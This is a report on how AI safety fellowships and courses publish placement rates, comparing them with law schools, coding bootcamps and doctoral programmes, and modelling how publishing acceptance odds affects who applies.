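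In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% answered that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is separate from the 78% who worked on alignment, and it concerns publications, not jobs. It also combines alumni who were fairly sure with those who only thought it possible, and alumni can only guess what they would have done otherwise.

Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of alumni surveyed said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. She suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and presenting this as the effect of its training. That is possible, but motivation is weak evidence that someone would have entered the field without MATS. Many motivated people apply for years without success, perhaps because they lack the mentor and the reference that MATS provides.

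Rejected applicants could provide better evidence. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who scored just above a programme's cut-off with people who scored just below it. Application scores are poor at distinguishing between such people, so the two groups should be about equally able on average. If 40% of those who narrowly got in have AI safety jobs eighteen months after the decision, compared with 25% of those who narrowly missed, the programme probably raised their placement rate by about 15 percentage points. None of the 17 programmes she audited has published any comparison with rejected applicants, although most already hold scores and contact details they could start with. They would first need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data this way.

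Replying to Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS cautioned that the programme exists mainly to speed strong people into AI safety careers, and that people who could go straight into a job would presumably do so. He also opposed another commenter's suggestion that MATS fill some places by lottery, because its mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows. Thomas-Walters answered that her design needs no lottery, since it uses decisions the programme has already made, and that it could measure speed by recording how long each person took to find a first job.

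Other commenters pointed out that the comparison covers only people near the cut-off, whereas a programme may do most of its good through two or three exceptional fellows. That objection might matter a great deal to a funder, but an ordinary applicant has more in common with the people near the cut-off, so the narrower result is more useful for honest recruitment. Small cohorts are a bigger obstacle. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so most programmes would have to pool their results.

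Funders also need to know whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. If so, the programme changed who got the job without adding anyone to the field. Applicants can ignore this, because they want to know whether the programme improves their own chances. Until somebody measures that effect, a programme that advertises its placement rate should add that it doesn't know how many of its alumni would have found such jobs without it. Otherwise readers will assume that the programme deserves credit for all of those jobs.

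### What programmes publish now

Programmes publish such different information about outcomes that applicants can hardly compare them. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows in its Fellows Program joined the company to work full time on AI safety, and that many more went to work on safety elsewhere. The 35% covers a single employer, so it isn't directly comparable with other programmes' rates, but it is unusually clear. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* contains no rate. It names 27 alumni and their employers out of more than 200 fellows, or at most 13%. It lists one of them at a research centre, although a profile on the same page says she now works at Microsoft.

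| Programme | What it publishes | What an applicant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field | Method, results by cohort, number not traced |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni "have gone on to work" in it | Dates, and how many still do |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic full time | Number in safety jobs elsewhere |
| BlueDot | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | Definition, number of graduates, method |
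| ERA | 27 named alumni | Results for everyone else |
| ARENA | Outcome reports that state their limitations | A rate on the same basis as other programmes |
| Pivotal | No placement rate, as far as is apparent | A rate |

BlueDot's 25% figure is also much less informative than its old study. It seems hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly 1,000 of its former students work full-time in AI safety, which would be under 10% of the more than 10,000 people it has trained. Both could be true if many of those people never graduated, or if "impactful roles" include work outside AI safety, but BlueDot would have to confirm that.

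Smaller programmes have sometimes been more open. The Talos fellowship gives both numbers behind its placement rate, 58 of 83 alumni, although Thomas-Walters found them only in an appeal for donations. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it, including the least flattering estimate. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, in which it reported the response rate and tried to adjust for people who hadn't answered. It also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

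### A model disclosure

The table below is for an invented ten-week fellowship that ended on 31 January 2025. Every participant appears in exactly one outcome line, so those lines add up to 100. A programme with only a dozen fellows should combine several cohorts, because a line with one person in it could identify them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People who started | 100, of whom 96 finished |
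| Already working in AI safety when they applied | 6 |
| Date of count | 31 July 2026, eighteen months after the end |
| Method | 58 answered a survey; staff traced 22 more through public profiles |
| **Outcomes** | |
| Paid AI safety job, outside frontier laboratories | 22 |
| Paid job on a frontier laboratory's safety team | 10 |
| Independent safety research with a grant | 9 |
| Doctorate on an AI safety topic | 7 |
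| Another fellowship | 8 |
| Unpaid safety work | 5 |
| Other job at a frontier laboratory | 3 |
| Job or study outside the field | 11 |
| Looking for work and doing none of the above | 5 |
| Not traced | 20 |
| **Rates** | |
| Placement rate (paid AI safety jobs) | 32%; at most 52% if everyone not traced has one |
| Placement rate for newcomers to the field | 26 of 94, or 28%; at most 49% |
| Placement rate at six months | 21% |
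| Comparison with rejected applicants | 13 of the 40 fellows just above the cut-off had paid AI safety jobs, against 9 of the 40 applicants just below it |

The comparison suggests that the fellowship raised a borderline applicant's chances by 10 percentage points. But the groups are so small that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 29, and the programme should publish that range too.

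A less careful recruiter could look at the same 100 people, drop the 20 whom nobody traced, count every kind of safety work including the unpaid kind, and advertise that 76% of alumni work on AI safety. An advertisement with room for only two sentences can do better:

> "Of the 100 people who started our winter 2024–25 fellowship, 32 had a paid job in AI safety eighteen months later, including six who already worked in the field when they applied. We couldn't trace 20 of the others."

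## How law schools, coding bootcamps and doctoral programmes disclose outcomes

Applicants to a fellowship have to trust the people who calculated its placement rate, however careful the calculation. Applicants to American law schools and coding bootcamps faced the same problem, usually with far more money at stake. Law schools now follow compulsory reporting rules, while some bootcamps and life science departments have agreed to voluntary ones.

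### When "a job is a job"

The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits US law schools, has long required them to report how many graduates have jobs. Its Standard 509 also required them to publish "basic consumer information", including placement rates. Yellen notes in *The Bar Examiner* that schools typically put employment statistics on their websites and in recruiting materials.

The ABA's employment figures counted nearly any work. Kyle McEntee co-founded Law School Transparency, a non-profit that campaigned for schools to publish more detailed results. In April 2011 he told the ABA that in its figures "a job is a job" (McEntee, 2011, *Statement of Kyle P. McEntee*). He also complained that the ABA took about two years to release them. A student who applied in 2011 and graduated in 2014 would have judged her prospects by the experience of people who left law school about five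 years before her.

New York Law School reported that about 92% of its 2010 graduates were employed within nine months. Nine graduates who later sued the school alleged that it would have counted someone working part time in a coffee shop as employed in "business". Nationally, only about 40% of law graduates found full-time legal work, according to figures cited in the ruling on their case, *Gomez-Jimenez v New York Law School* (Schweitzer, 2012). The school also gave an average salary of $107,343 for 2010 graduates in private practice, but only 26% of its employed graduates had supplied salary information.

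The school published some of the missing detail for that year. About 80% of graduates held jobs that required or preferred a law degree, and the school funded the jobs of 5.5% of those employed. According to the complaint, it had not given applicants either figure for the classes of 2005 to 2009.

### Why the graduates lost in court

The nine graduates claimed that the school had broken New York's consumer protection law, committed fraud and negligently misrepresented its results. Schweitzer dismissed the case in March 2012, before trial. He described college graduates considering law school as "a sophisticated subset of education consumers" who could compare the school's figures with national statistics and published rankings.

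An appeal court upheld the dismissal that December. *Gomez-Jimenez v New York Law Sch* (Acosta, 2012) called the figures "unquestionably incomplete" but not false. The school had never said the jobs were full time, and it had disclosed that its salary figures came from small samples. In Judge Acosta's view, a business does not break the consumer law by publishing truthful information and letting customers make their own assumptions.

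The fraud claim failed because the figures were not false. The graduates also accused the school of concealing the truth and of negligent misrepresentation, but both claims required a special relationship between the school and its applicants. The court held that they had dealt at arm's length, as ordinary buyers and sellers do.

Acosta criticised the school's "statistical gamesmanship", doubted that all college graduates were as sophisticated as Schweitzer supposed, and wrote that law schools have "at least an ethical obligation of absolute candor to their prospective students". His ruling is hard to reconcile with the rule about half-truths discussed earlier, since a school that publishes an employment rate has already started to describe its graduates' jobs. Under the ruling, applicants may have little legal protection when a school publishes a true employment rate without defining what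 counts as employment.

A judge also dismissed a $50 million suit by graduates over Albany Law School's reported employment rate of about 95%, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge Dismisses Suit Alleging Misleading Jobs Stats at Albany Law School*. The suit was one of 15 class actions against law schools.

Anna Alaburda, who graduated with honours from Thomas Jefferson School of Law in San Diego in 2008, sued the school in May 2011, and her case went to trial. She had to drop her class action and continue alone, as The National Jurist's *Jury rules for Thomas Jefferson over graduate who alleged fraud* reports. She asked for $125,000 for lost income, tuition and fees. The school's lawyer answered that she had turned down a job and had not shown that the school's statistics caused her lack of full-time legal work, according to the ABA Journal.

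In March 2016 the jury rejected Alaburda's claim by nine votes to three. It concluded that the school had made mistakes but had not intentionally misled students, according to Quartz's *A law school has won a court case about its own worth*. She had by then spent almost five years on the case, and a win would have come too late to help her choose a law school.

### What law schools must publish now

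In July 2011, two months after Alaburda sued, the ABA sent law schools revised instructions for reporting placement data. It later rewrote Standard 509.

Law schools now report what graduates are doing on 15 March, about ten months after most of them finish. They separate jobs that require admission to the bar from jobs where a law degree is only an advantage. They also report whether each job is full time and long term, and the type of employer. LSD.law, a website for applicants, explains that schools list the jobs they fund separately, so they cannot hide them in their employment rates.

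The figures also appear much sooner. John Marshall Law School's *ABA Required Disclosures* already includes a 2026 report on people who graduated in 2025. The same page has reports for the three preceding classes, so an applicant can see whether results are improving.

A law school may publish more data than the ABA requires, but the additional data must be "complete, accurate, and not misleading to a reasonable law school student or applicant". UNC School of Law (2021) quotes this rule above its extra figures and warns that the ABA does not audit those figures. Field-builders could apply the same rule to advertisements, because a programme with a careful outcome report might still quote the report's most flattering line in an advertisement.

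Not all law schools complied at first. Above the Law's *When Even Members of the T14 Don’t Comply With ABA Standards* (2013) reported lapses even among the 14 schools that usually top the national rankings. The ABA had required annual employment surveys since 2012, but an independent firm first audited them in 2016. It checked whether ten randomly chosen schools had reported results accurately and could document them, according to Above the Law's *Stat of the Week* (2016).

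### What happened to applications

By March 2013, law school applications were heading for a 30-year low. Above the Law attributed the fall to growing awareness that entry-level legal jobs had dried up. The timing does not establish that honest figures drive applicants away.

The new rules came after the recession had damaged the legal job market. Applicants could learn about this from newspapers, the lawsuits, or friends who had graduated and could not find work. Some would have stayed away even if every school had kept advertising a rate of 92%. Others may have stayed away because of the debt. Law School Transparency's *2018 Report* (2018) put the average graduate's borrowing for law school at about $96,000 at public schools and $134,000 at private ones.

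A better test would compare schools with each other. Suppose two schools had both advertised 92%, and the new reports showed that 75% of graduates from the first and 35% from the second held full-time legal jobs. If the figures influenced applicants, the second school should have lost more of them. A national total cannot separate this effect from that of the recession, which affected both schools.

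### The bootcamps' voluntary standard

Coding bootcamps teach programming in months and usually attract people who want a new job quickly. In 2017 a group of them set up the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR) so that its members would calculate their results in the same way.

Under CIRR's standard, a school puts each graduate in one category based on what they are doing 180 days after finishing, such as a full-time job in the field, part-time or contract work, a job at the school itself, a job outside the field, or still looking. Graduates the school can't reach have their own category. Readers can therefore see how much of a high employment rate comes from short contracts or from graduates the school hired as teaching assistants.

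The standard has weaknesses, though. The employment rate excludes students who enrolled but did not graduate. Schools also collect the information from their own former students and classify each job themselves, so the results depend on their records and how strictly anyone checks them.

A more basic weakness is that membership is voluntary, so a school can join after a good year and leave after a bad one. An applicant comparing five bootcamps may not notice that one no longer publishes a report, especially if its home page shows a higher number than the other four do.

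### BloomTech's two sets of figures

BloomTech, known as Lambda School until 2022, ran online programming courses that lasted six to nine months. Most students paid through an income-share agreement, under which they owed the school 17% of their pre-tax income once they earned at least $50,000 a year in a related job. They stopped after 24 monthly payments or a total of $30,000. The school advertised the arrangement with the line "We don't get paid until you do".

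The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) investigated the coding school BloomTech and its chief executive, Austen Allred. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) compares the placement rates BloomTech advertised with those it reported privately to investors.

| Period or group | Advertised rate | Rate reported to investors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 86% hired within six months | Closer to 50% |
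| 2019 onwards | At least 71% | Closer to 50% |
| 2020 graduates | At least 71% | Around 30% in the first half of 2021 |

Allred also tweeted that one cohort had a 100% placement rate. He later admitted in a private message that the cohort had one student.

BloomTech's incentives also differed from what it claimed. It often sold students' agreements to investors soon after they signed, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each, so it received money whether or not the students found work. In internal documents that the CFPB found, the school acknowledged that it could profit by enrolling more students each month and placing fewer than half of them in qualifying jobs. These documents are more direct evidence than this report had earlier, when it based the suspicion that recruiters gain from large numbers on incentives alone.

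The order fined BloomTech $64,235 and Allred $100,000. The CFPB would have fined each of them $5 million if it had not accepted that they were unable to pay. The order also banned the school permanently from consumer lending and Allred from student lending for ten years, and cancelled the agreements of some graduates who had not had a qualifying job in the past year. BloomTech and Allred accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

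BloomTech's order appears to be still in force, although the CFPB, under new leadership, had terminated or modified over twenty final orders by the end of 2025 (CFPB, *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB* (Protect Borrowers et al., 13 July 2026) does not list the order, and the CFPB's case page, *BloomTech Inc., d/b/a Bloom Institute of Technology or BloomTech*, does not mention a termination. Unless the CFPB takes new action, most of the order's terms expire in April 2029, and Allred's ban lasts until 2034.

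BloomTech and New York Law School both faced a legal test of whether a reasonable consumer would be misled. The law school won because its employment figure was true on a very loose definition of a job. BloomTech advertised job placement rates well above the more accurately calculated ones it gave investors. A fellowship that advertises "80% of our alumni work in AI safety" without defining the work resembles the law school much more than BloomTech. The claim might be legally acceptable, but an applicant would still learn little from it about her chances of a salary.

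### Doctoral programmes

A doctorate can lead to many careers, and students may not know at the start which one they want. In the life sciences, many people began doctorates hoping to become professors, but universities had far too few posts for them. In late 2017, American universities and research institutions formed the Coalition for Next Generation Life Science to give future students better information.

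Members agree to publish how many people they admit, how many complete the degree, how long it takes, and what their alumni do afterwards. They also agree to publish information about postdoctoral researchers, who work on temporary contracts after their doctorates. Applicants benefit from seeing all of these figures, because a department whose alumni mostly get good jobs might still take seven years to train them or lose a third of its students before they finish.

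Universities in the life sciences can also record the sector someone works in separately from the type of career and the tasks involved. A biologist at a drug company might be listed with business as her sector and research as her career. AI safety programmes could do the same for the disputed jobs at frontier laboratories, recording the employer in one column and the work in another.

The scheme is voluntary, and each institution traces its own alumni and publishes the results on its own website, so completeness varies. Two members may cover different years or trace different shares of their former students. Postdoctoral researchers are particularly hard to trace because they may stay only a year or two and never receive a degree from the university. The coalition's commitments are a good list of what to disclose, but they do not guarantee that an applicant can compare two departments item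 by item.

### What AI safety programmes could copy

Definitions are the most valuable thing for AI safety programmes to copy, and the hardest. Law schools can ask whether a job requires admission to the bar, which is a question of fact. AI safety work requires no licence, so a programme must decide whether, for example, an engineer who makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests is doing safety work. A shared standard would need a written rule with examples of difficult cases, and someone outside the programme to settle disputes.

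How to report jobs that a programme funds itself needs less debate. The ABA already requires law schools to report them separately, and MATS could do the same with the extensions that most of its fellows receive.

Measuring outcomes on a common date also helps. Law schools can use 15 March because most of their students graduate in May and so have had the same time to find work. AI safety fellowships finish in different months, and MATS now runs three programmes a year. It would suit them better to measure outcomes at fixed intervals after each programme ends, such as the six and eighteen months suggested earlier.

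CIRR requires every graduate to appear in the results, but AI safety programmes should go further and account for everyone who started. They should also agree on how to count people who attend several programmes. If the same 50 people complete two fellowships and then find jobs, both fellowships can truthfully report 50 placements, and a donor who adds the figures will count 100.

Outside checking can be quick. A checker could draw ten names at random from a cohort of 30 and ask the programme for evidence of each outcome, which would take less than two hours at ten minutes a person. If the programme had misclassified six of the 30, the checker would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one error. The chance would fall to 33% if the programme had misclassified only one, but this is acceptable because a single error changes the rate by only about three percentage points.

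### What does not carry over

AI safety courses are mostly free and fellowships usually pay, so participants don't finish with a law graduate's debt. This weakens the case for rules as strict as the ABA's, but programmes still have reason to disclose outcomes. An engineer who gives up a $150,000 salary to spend a year on fellowships and applications could lose about as much money as a law student borrows, even without taking on debt.

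AI safety programmes also face weaker legal pressure. The CFPB could act against BloomTech because its income-share agreements were loans, and a free course that lends no money would not give the agency the same grounds. New York's consumer law covers conduct aimed at consumers, and the court in Acosta applied it because the law school was selling its services. Someone who had paid nothing might also struggle to prove losses, as graduates who had paid tuition did. AI safety programmes therefore have to hold themselves to a higher standard than a court is likely to impose.

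Their cohorts are also much smaller. New York Law School had about 1,500 students, or roughly 500 per year, so one graduate changed its placement rate by about 0.2 percentage points. In a fellowship of 14, one person changes it by about seven points. This is another reason for small programmes to combine cohorts, and they should publish the number of people beside every percentage.

### The case for a shared standard

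No AI safety body appears to have adopted a shared standard for reporting outcomes. The closest proposal is Thomas-Walters's comparison of borderline applicants, but she designed it to measure a programme's effect. A shared standard would also need common categories for participants' jobs.

The best argument for a common standard is that candour can put the first programme that tries it at a disadvantage. Suppose one fellowship uses a strict definition and advertises a 32% placement rate, while a rival with identical results counts every kind of safety work and advertises 76%. Applicants and donors may prefer the rival. If both must use the same definition, honest reporting doesn't put either at a disadvantage.

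Field-builders reasonably object that a placement rate donors watch closely could make programmes more cautious about whom they admit. The safest way to raise the rate is to choose people who would have found jobs anyway, so a career changer with an unusual background might lose her place to someone with two previous fellowships. Reporting newcomers' outcomes separately would reduce this temptation but not eliminate it, because programmes could still choose the most employable newcomers.

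A standard could also encourage misleading comparisons. A 30-hour course open to almost everyone should not be expected to match the placement rate of a fellowship that accepts 5% of its applicants. The first version should therefore cover only selective research fellowships, which resemble each other fairly closely. Organisers of introductory courses could later agree on their own measures, such as how many people went on to further training and how many went back to what they were doing before.

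Small organisations will worry about the work, and a programme with three staff cannot produce the reports that a law school can. But most of the information is already in application forms and alumni surveys, and tracing 30 people at ten minutes each takes five hours. Some of that time would replace work staff already do to prepare figures for advertisements and grant applications.

Getting programmes to take part would be harder. The ABA can require law schools to disclose outcomes because they need its accreditation, whereas bootcamps can leave CIRR. AI safety has no accrediting body, but a small number of large donors pay for most of the training. If Coefficient Giving and two or three others made a common outcome table a condition of their grants, programmes could no longer withhold poor results.

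Donors should pay for the tracing and the outside checks, and promise not to cut a programme's funding just because its first honest figure is lower than the one it previously advertised. They would also need to publish the tables where applicants can find them. Otherwise donors would know more about the results than applicants do, just as BloomTech's investors knew more than its students.

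## How candour could change who applies

When a fellowship publishes its acceptance rate where applicants will see it, some will decide not to apply. Field-builders disagree about whether that is a loss. They should try to avoid deterring people who would add something the field would otherwise lack. A fellowship might deter 300 applicants without losing any such person, while an employer with a hard-to-fill post might have to leave it empty after deterring one.

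### Capable people who rule themselves out

The argument against publishing the odds is that they discourage the wrong people. A capable but modest reader who sees a success rate of 3% assumes that the successful applicants must all be better than she is and doesn't apply, while an overconfident reader expects to be one of them and applies anyway.

Pivotal shares this worry. It told readers to expect an acceptance rate of roughly 3.5%, and warned that highly promising candidates might fixate on that number and rule themselves out. It also worried about people applying when they had too little to gain, but thought this was rare. It has since offered $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant, so it evidently believes some good candidates would not otherwise apply.

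The same disagreement came up in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* Siobhan Ball, a job-seeker who had applied for about 25 roles, wrote that if she were ever hiring she might tell readers, "if you're not confident in your fit, save yourself the trouble". Bella, who had run five hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours, replied that she would not, because people judge their own fit badly and some, including women and people from ethnic minorities, are more likely to rule themselves out of jobs they would do well. She was also most excited by candidates with good judgement, organisation and social skills, but job advertisements tend to list role-specific skills because those are easier to describe. A warning to the unsure could therefore put off the candidates she most wanted.

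Ball answered that she had been exaggerating out of frustration, but she defended part of the idea. She thought that people who doubt their own fit may be the best judges of it, and, herself a woman from an ethnic minority, she did not think recruiters should second-guess them. Bella disagreed because some people's lack of confidence has little to do with their skill.

Bella's objection is strong against Ball's sentence, which asks people to sort themselves by confidence, but weaker against publishing the odds. If confidence has little to do with skill, discouraging odds will deter about the same share of strong and weak applicants, so the pool will shrink but its average quality won't fall. The pool might still become less fair if women drop out more often than equally able men, which a count of strong applicants won't show.

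Modesty aside, strong applicants could still be easier to put off because they tend to have better alternatives. An engineer with a good job has more to lose by pursuing a 3% chance than a student with a free summer. Careless applicants, meanwhile, may ignore the odds completely, since someone who lets software fill in the forms loses almost nothing by applying. One participant in the thread guessed that over 800 of the 1,200 applications for one post were automated or very low-effort.

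### Why the people who stay may be better matched

The opposing argument is that readers know a good deal about themselves and will use the odds sensibly. Someone who has never run an experiment, and learns that nearly all successful applicants had, can decide not to spend a weekend applying. Those who still apply know what they face and have a reason to prepare. One person who had spent a year applying for effective altruist jobs wrote that they would have chosen positions more carefully and explored other careers sooner if they had known about the competition.

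Fewer applications would also give reviewers a little more time for each one. At five minutes each, 1,000 applications take about 83 hours to read. If only 700 people apply, reviewers can spend about seven minutes on each in the same total time. The extra two minutes might help with borderline cases, but they won't fix a weak selection method.

The field can also lose good people later if programmes don't tell applicants the odds and those who are disappointed discourage their friends from applying. Application numbers don't show this loss, because they leave out people who heard a bad story and never applied.

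### A model with 1,000 readers

Suppose 1,000 people read an advertisement for a fellowship with 35 places, and all of them would apply if the advertisement did not mention the odds. Of them, 100 are strong, meaning they would do well on the fellowship. Each application takes three hours.

The programme then adds its 3.5% acceptance rate to the advertisement, and 30% of readers, strong and weak alike, decide not to apply. The programme still has 70 strong applicants for 35 places, so it can fill every place with a strong fellow. The 300 people who decided not to apply save 900 hours between them.

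Three hours per application may be too low an estimate. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant recorded spending 22 hours on an application to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on forms for particular research streams, and five on tests. If all 300 people would otherwise have spent that long, they would save 6,600 hours, although many would probably have dropped out before the tests.

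The model treats all strong applicants as equally good, so it leaves out the drop in fellows' average ability when fewer strong applicants apply. If their ability follows a normal distribution, the best 35 of 100 are on average about 1.06 standard deviations above the mean for strong applicants, and the best 35 of 70 only about 0.80. Fellows' average ability would therefore fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or by half that if selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance, as in the earlier calculation about larger pools. This loss is small, but it might matter to a programme that depends on a few exceptional fellows.

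Selection also matters when strong and weak readers leave at different rates. Suppose reviewers recognise 60% of strong applicants, mistake 5% of weak ones for strong, and choose the 35 fellows at random from everyone who passes. In every row after the first, 300 people leave and save 900 hours between them.

| Who leaves | Strong applicants left | Strong fellows if selection is perfect | Strong fellows if selection is imperfect |
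|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 35 | 20 |
| 30 strong, 270 weak | 70 | 35 | 20 |
| 60 strong, 240 weak | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| 10 strong, 290 weak | 90 | 35 | 22 |

With perfect selection, the fellowship could still fill every place with a strong fellow even if candour led 65 of the 100 strong readers to leave. Real programmes make selection mistakes, so they have less protection. If the odds put off twice as many strong readers as in the neutral case, the fellowship ends up with 15 strong fellows instead of 20. If the odds mostly put off weak readers, it gains two strong fellows.

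With the same numbers, publishing only an average can mislead applicants. Before anyone leaves, a strong applicant has a 20% chance of a place and a weak one has less than 2%, so the advertised 3.5% is wrong for both. A strong applicant who believes it underestimates her chances by a factor of nearly six. The programme could reduce that error by being more candid, for example by publishing separate acceptance rates for people who had already completed a research project and for everyone else.

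A programme could instead shrink the pool by closing applications early. In the discussion of Nick's post, Aïda Lahlou supported closing after a fixed number, such as the first 70. That could work for a single vacancy, since about seven of the 70 would be strong if early applicants were typical. At that rate, a fellowship with 35 places would need about 350 applications just to expect 35 strong ones. A cap also favours people who check job boards every morning over people with small children or demanding jobs.

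### A post that few people can fill

Suppose a research organisation has three openings for senior researchers, and only five suitable people see the advertisement. If the same 30% are deterred, an average of 3.5 will apply. If each person decides independently, there is a 16% chance that fewer than three apply and at least one post stays empty. That chance rises to 50% if half of suitable people are deterred, and falls below 1% if only 10% are. Even with three applicants, a post could stay empty if one of them accepts another job.

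If a candid advertisement deters a strong candidate, the time it saves unsuitable applicants does little to make up for the loss. If 200 unsuitable people also read the advertisement and 60 decide not to apply, they save 180 hours in total, but the organisation may lose a researcher who could have supervised three juniors for years.

Employers seem to feel this difference. A participant in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* cited a survey of people who help run the effective altruism movement, in which the median respondent valued the gap between a first- and second-choice candidate at $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. Ball gave the survey little weight, saying that only seven people had answered. Another participant thought respondents probably overestimated how reliably they could identify the best candidate, and suggested repeating a hiring process five times might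 produce three or four different winners. The dollar amounts are therefore doubtful, but losing a senior candidate plausibly costs an employer much more than losing a junior one.

How far candour harms recruitment depends on whether a role has more suitable applicants than openings, and on which readers it deters. For a popular junior fellowship, the harm is probably small unless strong candidates are much easier to discourage than weak ones. It could be large for a senior role that few people are suited to.

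Recruiters can sometimes tell which case they are in from how often employers readvertise a post. Lauren, who works for an organisation that publishes animal advocacy jobs, reported in the same thread that employers had reposted 18% of about 380 high-impact vacancies from 2021 to 2024, compared with 2.5% of the others. Some difference was to be expected, because her definition of "high-impact" included a need for scarce skills. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for AI safety.

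### Redirecting people instead of losing them

In the model so far, everyone who doesn't apply is lost to the field. But a reader who decides against a crowded fellowship may apply for other AI safety work instead. At least 65 of the 100 strong readers won't get a place on the fellowship, whatever the advertisement says. If ten of them instead apply for and get security posts that lack good candidates, the fellowship can still fill its places and the field gains ten people.

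An acceptance rate alone gives readers a reason not to apply but no alternative. An advertisement could also name roles that are hard to fill, for example by saying that the fellowship accepts 3.5% of applicants while AI companies have many openings for experienced security engineers. A security engineer who had planned to retrain as a researcher could then apply for work she already knows how to do. Candour about these roles could even increase useful entry to the field by encouraging the few people who can fill them.

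Job-seekers may need this information because they can't see where other people are applying. Bhole, Fradkin and Horton point out in *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search* that they may apply to crowded vacancies and overlook others with little competition. In their experiments, which the next section discusses, showing the number of earlier applicants redirected some job-seekers.

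SPAR, a programme that matches participants with research mentors, already gives advice of this kind. It warns that famous mentors and prestigious organisations usually attract more applicants, and encourages people who want those projects to apply but to consider others too. Its published acceptance rates for autumn 2025 were 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. These figures can help readers decide how many projects to apply to, which a single average couldn't. They don't prove that sending more applications caused the higher rates, since people who send more may also be better prepared. Each application also takes time.

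Other redirections require much more of the reader. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, the job-seeker's essay described earlier, steers people away from crowded entry-level posts and towards useful projects. For a reader without savings, an unpaid project may only postpone the search for a paid job.

Recruiters can redirect people only to work they could realistically get. Telling a recent graduate that the field needs research managers explains why she was rejected, but it doesn't qualify her to be one. It is also unclear how many jobs attract few applicants. Bella was willing to bet that many valuable vacancies received few or no applications from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, and noted that the 80,000 Hours board listed 715 jobs at the time. Ball replied that even small and newly founded organisations had usually received 300 to 400 applications when she applied. She asked whether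 any paid job on the board received very few applications, but Bella did not have the data.

A popular recommendation can also go out of date quickly. If a widely read guide sends 1,000 people towards 30 security vacancies, they may face more competition there than for the jobs they had been pursuing.

### What nobody has measured

The numbers in the model are invented, apart from Pivotal's acceptance rate and the hours one applicant spent on MATS. The most important numbers are the shares of strong and weak readers who would leave after seeing the odds, and no AI safety organisation appears to have published them. Without them, nobody can say which row of the table is closest to reality.

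It is also unknown how many readers of a typical advertisement would be strong candidates, how many suitable people exist for each senior role, and how many people who don't apply go on to other work in the field. The evidence on selection is slightly better, but the mentors' ratings that MATS analysed cover only people it admitted, so they don't show how many strong applicants it turned down.

A large fellowship could test how candour affects its applicant pool during an ordinary application round. It would show half of its website's visitors an advertisement that includes the acceptance rate and the other half one that omits it. Reviewers would then score all the applications without knowing which version each applicant had seen. If 90 high-scoring applicants came from one half and 88 from the other, the fellowship would have little reason to hide the acceptance rate.

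## What experiments on candid recruiting found

No AI safety organisation appears to have published an experiment on candid recruiting. The closest evidence comes from ordinary employers, job boards and online labour markets, where researchers told people about a job's drawbacks, the number of applicants or the qualifications required, and recorded how they responded.

### Telling recruits about the drawbacks

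A realistic job preview is a recruiting message that states a job's drawbacks as well as its attractions. For example, a hospital might give prospective nurses a booklet that describes the night shifts and difficult patients alongside the satisfactions of the work. Such a booklet could reduce resignations in several ways. It may lower recruits' expectations, so the job disappoints them less. People who would dislike the work may withdraw before they are hired. Recruits may also feel more loyal to an employer who was honest with them.

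Phillips (1998), in *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes*, combined 40 studies of previews, 26 of them published. In general, people who received a preview had lower initial expectations, performed better, and were less likely to drop out during recruitment or to leave the job. The lower dropout rate during recruitment doesn't fit well with the idea that previews work by making unsuitable people withdraw, which should have raised it. The improvement in retention was small and depended on conditions such as how complex the work was.

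The result on dropping out is only mildly reassuring for a fellowship that wants to publish its odds, because it leaves out anyone who read an honest advertisement and never entered the recruitment process. QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a summary for US child welfare agencies, warns that previews make an employer less attractive and advises care where there are too few applicants to fill the vacancies. It suggests giving the preview after hiring instead. That may protect the number of applicants, but it would be a poor solution in AI safety, where a recruit may have resigned from another job by then.

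Some of the research also concerns people who already have the job. Hom et al. (1998), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Theoretical Mechanisms Underlying Realistic Job Previews*, gave a frank booklet to 82 newly hired nurses during their orientation and a traditional recruitment brochure to 76 others. This design can help explain why previews affect how long people stay, but it can't show whether they affect who applies.

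Another difference is that a preview describes what a job is like, while a newcomer to AI safety mainly needs to know how likely she is to get one. A recruiter could be completely frank about short contracts and failed experiments without mentioning the odds of being hired.

### Showing how many others have applied

LinkedIn tested giving job seekers information closer to their odds of being hired. For 16 days in March 2012, it randomly selected a quarter of the 2.3 million members who were looking at jobs and showed them how many people had already applied or clicked to apply for each job they opened. The other members saw the same postings without the number. *The More You Know* (Gee, 2017) analysed the first job each member opened.

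Among members whose first job was one they could apply for on LinkedIn itself, 2.54% of those who did not see the number completed an application. Seeing it raised that share by 0.09 percentage points (a 3.5% relative increase), or about nine extra applications per 10,000 people.

Gee thought a large number of applicants might make a job look good or make the chance of getting it look poor. If either reaction had dominated, the effect would have grown or shrunk as the number rose, but she found no consistent pattern. In her 2014 survey of job-seekers, half said they would use the number to avoid competition and 22% said they would use it to find popular jobs, so the two reactions may partly have cancelled out.

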